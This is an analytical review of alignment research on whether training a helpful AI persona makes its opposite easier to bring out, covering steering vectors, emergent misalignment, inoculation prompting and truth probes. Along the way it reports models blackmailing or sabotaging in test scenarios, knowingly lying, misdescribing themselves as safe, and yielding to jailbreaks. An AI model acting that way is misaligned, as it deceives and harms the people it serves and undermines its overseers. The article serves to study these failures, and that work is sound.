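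All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Zeng and colleagues also asked a psychologist, who had not seen the results, which of 17 therapist traits were desirable. The psychologist chose seven, and six of those were natural in both models. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural in both. Desirable traits are defaults, as one would expect after training for good behaviour, and steering mostly brings out departures from them.

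But many of those departures are not opposites. Hyperbole gained the most from steering in both models. Impoliteness, which does reverse part of the assistant's persona, was near the top for Qwen3, but the top five for gpt-oss included sycophancy and excessive validation, which exaggerate helpfulness. If modest steering produces exaggerated kindness as easily as rudeness, the ease of producing rudeness isn't a sign that the persona created its opposite. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their vectors with random ones, so some of the gains may be ones that any disturbance to the model would produce. The model gpt-oss-20b also scored the answers, including its own.

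When a model's default lies between two extremes, it can be easy to steer toward either one. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that formal and informal tone were both among the ten most effective steering targets in a Qwen model and a Llama model. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the least effective in both models, although neither has an obvious opposite for training to suppress.

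Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, ran a test that comes closer to the remedy, because they measured each character from the default assistant. They took vectors for six characters from the collection that Lu and colleagues had released. Three were doubters (a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge) and three were agreeable (a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator). None of the vectors came from data about sycophancy. The researchers then gave two models 300 questions in which a user stated a philosophical opinion and asked the model to choose between two answers. They measured

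log p(answer that agrees with the user) − log p(other answer).

Steering toward the doubters lowered this figure in both models. In Gemma 2 27B, the average reduction was 68% as large as the reduction from a vector built specifically for sycophancy, and in Qwen 3 32B it was 98% as large. If agreeable characters were the exact opposite of doubters, steering toward them should have raised the figure by a similar amount. In Gemma, it raised the figure by 0.03 on average, and the effect varied between samples of questions.

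Gemma is the more informative model. It agreed with the user 60% of the time before steering, which left room for an increase. Qwen already agreed 84% of the time, and strong steering toward the pacifist made it repeat one phrase endlessly. Random vectors also lowered Qwen's figure, by 0.76 on average, so part of the doubters' effect in Qwen may be unrelated to doubt. In Gemma, random vectors lowered the figure by only 0.15, and each doubter lowered it by much more.

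The result is evidence against a single scale from doubt to agreement. But people would probably name someone gullible, not a peacekeeper, as the opposite of a skeptic. A vector's name is also a poor guide to its effect. Steering toward a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while in Qwen, reducing it required steering away from them.

### Which characters lie furthest from the Assistant

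One can also map many characters and look at what lies opposite the assistant, without choosing a pair of opposites in advance. Lu and colleagues elicited 275 roles from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts per role, which gives 1,200 answers per role. After discarding answers that didn't fit the role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on.

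The main component, resemblance to the default assistant, was nearly the same in all three models, with roles such as evaluator and consultant at the assistant's end. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the assistant was only 0.03 from the edge. These were the five roles at the far end, along with the five whose vectors had the lowest cosine with the assistant's own activations:

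| Model | Far end of the main component | Lowest cosine with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | Fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist |
| Qwen 3 32B | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | Poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch being |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | Procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot |

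Most of these characters, such as the bard and the hermit, differ from the assistant without opposing it. The zealot and the narcissist come closer to being opposites, but the lists they appear on also include a poet and a procrastinator. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Across all roles, distance from the assistant had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, so harm is more likely at greater distances, but distance doesn't predict which character will appear.

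In Qwen, the third component separated healers from wrongdoers, with a caregiver, a counselor and a healer at one end and a hacker, a spy, a saboteur and a smuggler at the other. If the assistant's opposite were a villain, one would expect the assistant to be among the healers. But on every component after the first, in all three models, the assistant was at least 0.27 from either edge.

The map of traits offers more support for an antagonist, at least in Llama, where its main component ran from diplomatic and supportive to petty and bitter. Opposed prompts guarantee that each trait vector has a negative, but they don't determine which traits group together, so this grouping is a finding about the model. In Gemma and Qwen, the far end was more excitable than hostile, with traits such as mercurial and edgy.

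Even this method partly determines what counts as the assistant's opposite. The Assistant Axis runs from the average role to the default assistant, so the opposite is the average of the other roles on a list that another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, helped write. If the list had been full of tyrants, that opposite would have been a tyrant. With the actual list, strong steering away from the assistant often produced mystical, theatrical prose, in one case from a judge who claimed to be "the gavel".

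Assistant training doesn't seem to have created this layout. When Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's role-play answers through its base model, the first three components closely matched those of the finished model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. But as with Drake and Eberstadt's base-model test, a model can recognise a character without tending to play it.

### Many vectors with the same effect

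Suppose someone avoids all these problems, measures a cruel vector from a suitable starting point and shows that adding it makes a model cruel. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that this wouldn't establish that the vector is how the model represents cruelty, because many other vectors would have the same effect.

Their argument uses the scores, called logits, that a model converts into probabilities for the next word. For mild steering with strength m, the logits o change approximately in proportion to the vector v:

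o(h + m·v) ≈ o(h) + m·J·v.

The matrix J records how much each logit responds to each activation. If some nonzero vector u has no effect on the logits, so that J·u = 0, then v plus any multiple of u steers the model exactly as v does. In that case, infinitely many vectors are equivalent, and steering cannot show which of them the model uses.

This undermines cosines as well. Suppose the kind character at (1, 0) and the cruel one at (−0.2, 1) each have a third coordinate that the logits ignore. The vectors (1, 0, 3) and (−0.2, 1, −3) still steer toward kindness and cruelty, but their cosine is −0.92. Changing the last number from −3 to 3 leaves the steering unchanged, but the cosine becomes +0.88. One could therefore present the same two effects as nearly opposite or closely aligned. It would be fairer to compare the characters by the cosine between their J·v vectors, which leaves out whatever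 the logits ignore. If the logits respond equally to the first two coordinates, that cosine is −0.20 in every version.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and used trained classifiers to score the resulting text for the trait. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered negligible. They also built a second vector for each trait from the main component of variation in the activations. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

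The experiments support a weaker claim than the theorem. The theorem holds for mild steering at a single point in a text, and a direction that doesn't affect the logits in one sentence may affect them in the next. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector changed the logits at least half as much as the steering had. The outputs were therefore different, even though the classifiers gave them similar scores for the trait. Similar scores are also weak evidence of equivalence unless both vectors had a sizeable effect. In a further test, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which is hard to call equivalent.

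Kelkar and colleagues provide independent evidence for the weaker claim. Their vectors for the doubting characters were nearly at right angles to the vector built for sycophancy, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value, but reduced sycophancy about as much as that vector did. This supports the claim at least in Gemma, where random vectors did little.

Finding a direction that produces evil answers does not show that it is "the" opposite of a model's persona. Zeng and colleagues could not build an evil vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil answers. They took one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to drop its scruples, and added it to the original model. The average evil score of the answers then reached as high as 62 out of 100, though with a very wide spread. The original model could therefore produce evil text under steering, but Zeng and colleagues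 rightly do not claim to have found a unique direction for it. Drake and Eberstadt's transplants likewise show that a direction can cause misbehaviour, but not that the model has only one such direction.

The ambiguity also weakens evidence against a counterpart. The cosine between a kind vector and a cruel one might be small because of large components that don't affect what the model writes, and the two could still be close to opposite in the components that do. Comparing a model before and after training avoids some of this difficulty, because the same vector can be used to measure both versions.

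## Does training a persona make its opposite easier to bring out?

The reach claim also calls for a before-and-after comparison, in this case of elicitation costs. Lee and colleagues describe the Waluigi effect as an empirical phenomenon, but the closest experiments each measure only part of it. If C is the number of example answers it takes to bring out a character, the full measurement is

R = log₂ [C(opposite) before / C(opposite) after] − log₂ [C(unrelated) before / C(unrelated) after],

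where "before" and "after" refer to training the persona. Suppose that training an assistant to dislike croissants cuts the cost of a croissant lover from 40 examples to 10, and the cost of a pirate from 40 to 20. Then R = 2 − 1 = 1. The croissant lover became four times as easy to bring out, but the training made the pirate twice as easy too, so only a factor of two is specific to the opposite.

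The control is necessary because training changes how strongly a model reacts to personas in general. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models before and after assistant training in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They gave each model a short description of a person, changed one attribute, such as tolerance for risk, and measured the shift in the log-odds of choosing one answer over another. Training multiplied the average size of these shifts by 0.76 to 4.96, depending on the model, and mostly left their direction unchanged. If a model reacts nearly five times as strongly to descriptions, a prompt for the assistant's opposite will work better, but so will a prompt for an unrelated persona, such as a cautious retiree.

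The change was also uneven across the 57 attributes. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. An experimenter who used a single unrelated persona for comparison could pick one that training had weakened, and would then wrongly find a Waluigi effect.

### Steering a model while it trains

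Drake and Eberstadt report the most striking apparent rebound. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice and subtracted a bad-persona direction from its activations throughout training. Without the subtraction, 24% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 38% at half strength and 50% at full strength. The full-strength rise was 23 to 27 percentage points in each of three repeats. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave 15.5% to 19.4% misaligned answers, so a general disturbance doesn't explain the result.

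This looks like a Waluigi effect, since the researchers pushed the model away from a bad character and got more of it. But Anthropic had already reported the reverse. Its researchers fine-tuned models on data that would normally teach bad traits, such as wrong answers to maths problems, and added the vector for the trait during training. The models mostly failed to acquire the trait and lost little or no general ability. Subtracting the vector after training also reduced the trait but made the models less capable. Anthropic compares adding the vector during training to a vaccine.

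A simple calculation accounts for both results. Suppose a model starts at 0 on a scale where positive numbers mean cruel and negative numbers mean kind, and the training data fit best at position t. During training, steering shifts the model by s and changes to the weights shift it by w. Minimising the loss ½(s + w − t)² gives w = t − s. When the steering stops, only the shift from the weights remains, so the model is at t − s.

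| Training data | Best fit t | Steering s | What the model keeps, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmful | 3 | +2 (toward cruel) | 1 |
| Harmful | 3 | −2 (away from cruel) | 5 |
| Kind | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Kind | −3 | −2 (away from cruel) | −1 |
| Kind | −3 | +2 (toward cruel) | −5 |

The optimiser compensates for whatever steering removes, and the model doesn't need to learn what steering already supplies. Drake and Eberstadt explain their result in the same way. Steering along a random direction would have little effect, because fitting the harmful data doesn't require any particular position along it.

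The calculation does not involve a second character, and it would apply equally to a model learning to write in capital letters while someone subtracted a direction for capitals. The harmful data train the model toward cruelty, whereas a developer training a kind assistant uses data that train it toward kindness. Steering away from cruelty during that training would then leave the model less kind than it would otherwise have become, but no crueller than it was at the start.

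Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model toward the bad persona while training it on insecure code, and it did not become broadly misaligned. They infer that pushing a model along a direction isn't enough to install a character. The calculation predicts the same outcome more simply, because the steering already supplies what the model would otherwise learn. The experiment is weak evidence either way, because insecure code hardly misaligns a model of that size.

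Removing the direction altogether had a different effect. In a larger model, Drake and Eberstadt deleted the component of the activations along the bad-persona direction throughout fine-tuning on insecure code, then tested the model without the deletion. Among its coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code almost as often. They think the result differs from the medical experiment's because the harm is hidden in the code but open in the medical advice.

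The operation itself may also explain the difference in results. An optimiser can cancel a fixed subtraction by learning more of the trait, but learning a component doesn't reduce the loss if the researchers delete that component at every step. The two experiments also differed in model size and fine-tuning method, so they can't separate these explanations.

In an older study, researchers told the chat versions of Llama 2 not to give the correct answer to a question. They needed 35 components of the network to account for the resulting fall in the forbidden word's probability, but a few other components, which they named "Waluigi components", consistently raised it. These components may only keep the model from being overconfident, for instance by leaving the forbidden word a chance of one in a thousand instead of one in 100,000. The word still became less likely overall. The effect also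 came from a prompt rather than training, and it concerned the model's avoidance of a word, which is very different from a character.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

The rate of 3.4% that Drake and Eberstadt found after training Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code applies to low-rank fine-tuning. When they let the same data change all the weights freely, the rate was 0.3%, and it stayed near zero in four repeats. They also varied the rank, which is the number of independent directions in which each weight matrix can change, and measured the cosine between the resulting shift in activations and the bad-persona direction:

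| Method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the bad-persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The rows for the three ranks come from single runs, which is why the figure for rank 32 differs from the 3.4% average.

Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank update has too little room to learn the narrow skill of writing flawed code, so training draws on a bad character the model already has. A full update has room to learn the skill without that character. In support, they found that moving the original model toward the bad persona lowered its loss on insecure code more than on secure code. After full fine-tuning, the same movement made almost no difference.

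Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the bad character without any visible rebound, and misaligned answers never exceeded 0.75% during training. If moving away from a character always strengthened a latent version of it, one might expect some sign of that here. But this is weak evidence against the claim that training a persona makes its opposite easier to bring out. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away by about as much, so the movement was a by-product of the method and not a result of the data teaching a good character. A low default rate of misbehaviour also doesn't show how much prompting it would take to raise that rate. When Drake and Eberstadt added the bad-persona direction back, at most 0.25% of answers were misaligned, but the same strengths also failed to produce misalignment in a model they had expected to respond.

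The result doesn't extend to other data or models either. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the same Qwen model misaligned about 22% of the time. Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning throughout their work on GPT-4o and did get misalignment from insecure code.

### What happens after training for good behaviour

A more direct test is to train a model to behave well and then see how easily it turns bad. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that the more a model had been trained to behave well, the faster it returned to its pretraining behaviour when researchers fine-tuned it in the reverse direction, an effect the paper calls rebound. Its theory treats training as data compression, in which the enormous pretraining set pulls on the model like a spring, and more alignment training stretches the spring further. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based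 Sample Selection* (2026), models in these experiments that had seen more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster when trained on bad ones, and larger models rebounded more.

This is a before-and-after measure of how hard the opposite is to bring out, using training instead of prompts, and it is the best support for the reach claim. But a model that starts higher and falls faster doesn't necessarily reach the bottom sooner. Suppose two models score 90 and 60 for good behaviour, and 100 bad examples close half the distance to a floor of 20. The better model drops 35 points to 55, and the other drops 20 points to 40. The better model deteriorates faster but remains better throughout. The reach claim requires the better-trained model to reach a given level of bad behaviour after fewer examples. Even then, the model is pulled back toward the whole mixture of pretraining text,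 not toward the opposite of the assistant, so an unrelated persona might return just as quickly.

Anthropic's work on Claude suggests that training a persona can make its opposite harder to bring out. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested Claude in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to get its way. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

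Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on conversations in which users faced their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them. These examples contained no temptation for the assistant, yet they reduced misbehaviour in the test scenarios as much as the earlier data did, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did best on a broader automated audit. This is the most important result for judging how far the training generalises. If a detailed account of good character also made its opposite easy to reach, one would expect at least some of the scenarios to bring that out. But the tests only gave Claude a reason to misbehave. They did not measure how much prompting it would take to turn the newly trained model into a villain.

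Kutasov and colleagues also found that good behaviour didn't always carry over to new situations. Training on scenarios like those in the tests nearly eliminated blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction. If so, narrow training leaves a bad character as easy to bring out as before. That is a practical problem, but a Waluigi effect would require training to make the character easier to bring out.

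Fine-tuning for warmth made three of four small models easier to jailbreak, which seems at first to support the claim that training a persona makes its opposite easier to bring out. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the models on a standard set of empathetic conversations. The success rate of jailbreaks rose from 40% to 75% in Qwen2.5, from 60% to 88% in Mistral and from 37% to 59% in SmolLM3. It fell slightly in Llama 3.1, where 94% of attacks worked before fine-tuning.

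Harmful answers became easier to get after warmth training, but the character giving them wasn't the opposite of a warm one. In one of Cheung and Yang's examples, a model trained for warmth answered a request for torture methods by suggesting some and promising to support the user at every step. That is excessive helpfulness, like that of Allan Brooks's Lawrence. Cheung and Yang also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened safety, so this loss of safety may have little to do with warmth.

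If training a virtue makes its opposite easier to bring out, the best-behaved models should also play villains most easily. Yi and colleagues instead report that models with strong safety training lost the most fidelity when they played bad characters rather than good ones, and that a model's general quality as a chatbot was a poor predictor of how well it played villains. Models often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. The results were similar whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing one.

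The comparison is rough, because the models came from different companies and Yi and colleagues had no measure of how much safety training each had received. From flawed but decent characters to selfish ones, scores fell most for Qwen3-Max (0.65 points) and Grok 4 (0.56), compared with 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores also measure how well a model plays a character, not how easily the character can be brought out. Each score starts at five and loses points for each inconsistency with the character, so a model that turned into a crude villain at the first request would still score badly.

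### Behaviour that a prompt brings back

Inoculation prompting deliberately asks for the unwanted behaviour, but only during training. Drake and Eberstadt tried it with insecure code, describing the code as a legitimate, requested security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0% in the assistant version of Qwen2.5 32B and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base version. The assistant version also wrote insecure code less often when nobody asked for it. In terms of the earlier calculation, the prompt already steers the model toward the trait, so training has to change the model less.

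But the behaviour doesn't disappear after inoculation. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated versions of Qwen2.5 7B against five kinds of harmful advice, using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt.

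Comparisons with untrained models confirm that the training made the bad behaviour easier to bring out. In *Conditional misalignment*, the harmless prompts that brought out misbehaviour in inoculated GPT-4.1 had no such effect on the original model or on one fine-tuned on secure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested prompts that resembled the training prompt, such as one placing the assistant in "quarantine mode". Before fine-tuning on risky advice, these prompts produced misalignment at the same rates as an ordinary prompt, at most 2%. After fine-tuning, they all raised misalignment. But the models had learned the bad behaviour from thousands of examples. These results therefore show that certain prompts can bring out bad behaviour a model was trained on, which is different from a good persona producing a bad one.

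Some of the prompts that bring the behaviour back contradict the training prompt, which recalls Nardo's argument that a rule suggests its own violation. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this prompt, most of the resulting models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% after training without it. When tested with the prompt, they did so nearly every time, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had the same effect.

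However, "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought out the Hitler persona, as did prompts that shared only a few words with the original, though the rates varied widely between runs. Similarity to the training prompt explains all of these cases, while opposition explains only one. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, and prompting it to give right answers did not make it misaligned.

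Kwon and colleagues measured how similar each prompt was to the inoculated training by comparing the model's activations just before it replied with its average activations during that training. This similarity predicted how strongly each prompt would bring back the bad behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.89, against 0.67 for similarity in the text's meaning. They chose the network layer that gave the strongest correlation, which probably inflates the result somewhat. The pattern was the same in models inoculated against writing in capital letters, with correlations of 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. Writing in capital letters isn't the opposite of any persona, so a suppressed habit can return without being linked to an opposite.

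How easily a trait can be brought out still depends on the wording of the training prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that after ordinary inoculation, models gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when a user typed the trait's English label. The rate was at most 8% when the researchers used an invented word in training instead. If the persona itself created its opposite, there would be no obvious reason for the rate to depend on which word the trainers chose.

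### Has anyone brought the counterpart out to suppress it?

Inoculation carries out only the first half of Lee and colleagues' "Waluigi shattering", because the trainers bring out the bad behaviour and never train against it. In Cheung and Yang's low-agreeableness method, the disagreeable character is the user. Fine-tuning on these conversations lowered the success rate of jailbreaks in all four models, from 94% to 51% in Llama 3.1 and by 2 to 16 points in the others. When Cheung and Yang also rewrote the assistant's side, they made it warm and calming, so the models learned to stay kind under hostility without playing the hostile part.

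In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models to agree with 45 statements of good traits, such as choosing words with care, and to disagree with 21 statements of bad ones, such as malice. At each step, they searched for a change to the model's activations that would make it give the wrong response, then trained it to give the right one despite that change. In effect, the procedure repeatedly brings out a bad response and suppresses it. After training, direct harmful requests to Llama 3 8B succeeded 5% of the time, down from 17%, and three automated attacks that had worked 12% to 27% of the time stopped working. The gains in Llama 2 were much smaller.

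The character described in the statements evidently mattered. When Le and colleagues reversed the targets, so that the model agreed with the bad traits, one attack succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the original model. The success rates of two other attacks changed by no more than two percentage points, and a fourth attack did slightly worse than on the original model. The main result, that training in good traits made harmful behaviour harder to bring out, is evidence against the claim that training a persona makes its opposite easier to reach. But the trained Llama 3 model also refused 97% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, and a model that cautious is hard to jailbreak whatever its character. Le and colleagues did not train a version on the same statements without changing the activations, so we can't tell from their results whether bringing out the bad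 responses helped.

Kutasov and colleagues describe a simpler version that uses a prompt. One of their system prompts tells Claude to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, which makes it misbehave more. They say that putting this prompt before well-behaved answers in the training data reduces misbehaviour more than training on the same answers without it. This matches the last row of the calculation, where the data are kind while something else pushes the model toward cruelty, and the model ends up kinder than the data alone would have made it. The benefit comes from the optimiser compensating for that push, so it would be the same whether the ruthless character was Claude's counterpart or a villain from the pretraining text.

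*Conditional misalignment* reports the most direct test, though the experiment was meant to find out whether later training repairs a corrupted model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 0.1% of the time. The rate was 0.41% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The two rounds of training therefore left the model slightly worse than it started, but a model that scores 0% has no room to improve. The researchers also did not train another copy on the 10,000 good examples alone and then compare how much prompting each copy needed before it misbehaved.

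## Is it a lasting character or a set of outputs?

If an organised, lasting character lies behind a model's cruel replies, the model should treat the character's claims as true, describe itself in a way that fits its behaviour, and keep the character when the subject changes or training continues. Most of the evidence on these three signs comes from studies of emergent misalignment, so it is more about bad characters in general than about the opposite of any particular persona.

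### Does the model believe what the character says?

A language model playing Aristotle will write that the Sun orbits the Earth. To find out whether its activations still mark that sentence as false, researchers use a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from statements already known to be true or false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. They applied it to the last token of each new statement s and rescaled the result:

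c(s) = [score(s) − mean score of false statements] / [mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements].

A typical falsehood therefore scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. If training makes a model treat a false claim as true, c should rise toward 1.

Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B 15 personas: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types of people from a period. For each persona, they collected claims that are false today but that the person would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Some versions of the model were only prompted with a description of the person, and others were fine-tuned on 300 answers in character. A more thorough method, character training, also taught the model a written account of the person's outlook and the person's self-reflections. For comparison, they made another copy emergently misaligned,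 which gave misaligned answers to 6% of open questions. They also had each model assert a false claim, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in c for the character's false claims | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim in later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a historical person | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
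| Character training on a historical person | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models answered questions about their identity in character 98% of the time, yet their activations hardly changed. They often withdrew false claims while staying in character, but defended claims that were true both in the character's time and today 65% of the time. The misaligned model defended harmful falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), so general stubbornness does not explain its answers. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play selects a persona, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview.

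The contrast is real but less sharp than it looks in the table. The 0.28 figure covers claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them, and these moved the most. Neutral falsehoods barely moved, and neither did some harmful claims that the model readily made. The 0.12 figure comes from an early layer, where the researchers found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on text in chat format. At the deeper layer they used for the misaligned model, falsehoods the person believed rose by 0.20 more than falsehoods the person would have rejected. Thorough training in a harmless character can therefore also change what a model treats as true. Emergent misalignment still had the larger effect when the researchers matched the amount of training, though that comparison used a simpler form of character training.

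### What a truth probe can show

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may not be truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this problem on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But a probe could do that by detecting the system prompt, which differed between the two. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33.

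The most serious confusion was between correctness and following instructions. In one test, a prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probes scored "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right one. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain statements, much like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, ranked the wrong answer higher about 93% of the time. In the test with character prompts, its AUC was only 0.61. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe reached an AUC of 0.92 in chat format, but they tested it on simple facts, not claims made in character.

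Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples that included questions the model was told to answer wrongly. The probe reached an AUC of 0.98 even when both answers followed the same character prompt. This is good evidence that a model playing a flat-earther still distinguishes what the assistant would say from what it is saying in character. It doesn't show who, if anyone, believes the assistant's claims. The researchers make the assistant's view the standard by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say.

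Longer conversations can have a larger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed finished conversations to Gemma 3 27B and used a probe on its activations to score how factual the right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions looked. In one conversation, the chatbot came to describe itself as a god with knowledge of chakras. By the end, the wrong answers to questions about that topic scored as more factual than the right ones, while the right answers to basic science questions still scored higher. The researchers had trained the probe partly on prompts instructing the model to answer everything backwards, so it was not simply tracking the expected answer. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

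These results are compatible because Von Klinski and colleagues tested single replies, while Lampinen and colleagues tested whole conversations, in which earlier turns give the model many reasons to treat the character's claims as settled. A prompted role may begin as a performance and later change what the model represents as fact, at least on the topic of the conversation. So "it is only playing a role" is a safer description of a single reply than of a reply late in a long conversation.

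### Lying instead of believing

A misaligned model might not believe its false statements. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, none of them harmful. They sorted the answers into five levels, from nearly right to nonsensical. When the training questions were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers, but on multiple-choice questions they still gave the right answers higher probability.

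The researchers then taught the model false facts about 12 recent events, one fact per training run. Every resulting model asserted its false fact. A truth probe measured how strongly each model still ranked the true version above the false one, and this "surviving belief" predicted the rate of misaligned answers with a correlation of 0.96. One fact, about Pluto, did not fit the pattern. Training text that described a coherent world in which the false fact was true produced deeper belief than text from a model told to assert the fact, and it led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

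Marks and colleagues' selection account offers a natural explanation. Someone who repeats a false statement that seems true to them is mistaken, but someone who repeats it knowing it is false is a liar, and liars tend to do other bad things. The result also changes how one should read the belief mark, because a model that represents its own statement as false might be reciting a part or playing a liar, and the probe gives the same reading in both cases. The correlation suggests that disbelief causes the misalignment but doesn't establish it, since there are only 12 facts and the probe may respond partly to how likely a statement is.

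Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' result is compatible with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding. Sturgeon and colleagues measured general claims about atrocities, while Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured the particular fact they had trained the model to deny. A person can lie about who won an election and also sincerely admire a tyrant.

### Does it describe itself accurately?

People with stable characters usually know something about their own character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each model 350 provocative questions, ten times each, and counted its response to a question as harmful if the worst answer scored above 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. They also showed each model descriptions of a careful AI system and a harmful one, and asked which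 it resembled more.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the harmful description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice described themselves accurately. The other three never did, although two of them behaved at least as badly. The division was similar but less sharp with Llama 3.1 70B, where the models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the harmful description 76% to 95% of the time and the others chose the careful one 86% to 99% of the time.

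In a second test, each model had to pick its own earlier answer from a pair. The insecure-code model picked correctly 97% of the time when its own answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every pair contained one harmful and one harmless answer. A model that always picked the harmless one would get nearly the same scores.

A model that does harm while claiming to be good may have no unified character, or it may be playing a hypocrite, since a competent villain would also choose the careful description. Another measurement by Weckauff and colleagues favours the first explanation. The three models that chose the careful description rated themselves 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 means fully misaligned, while the original model rated itself 0.04, and a good liar would have stayed near that score. Fine-tuning seems to have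 changed some parts of the model's self-description but not others. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were also nearly at right angles, which would allow one to change without the other.

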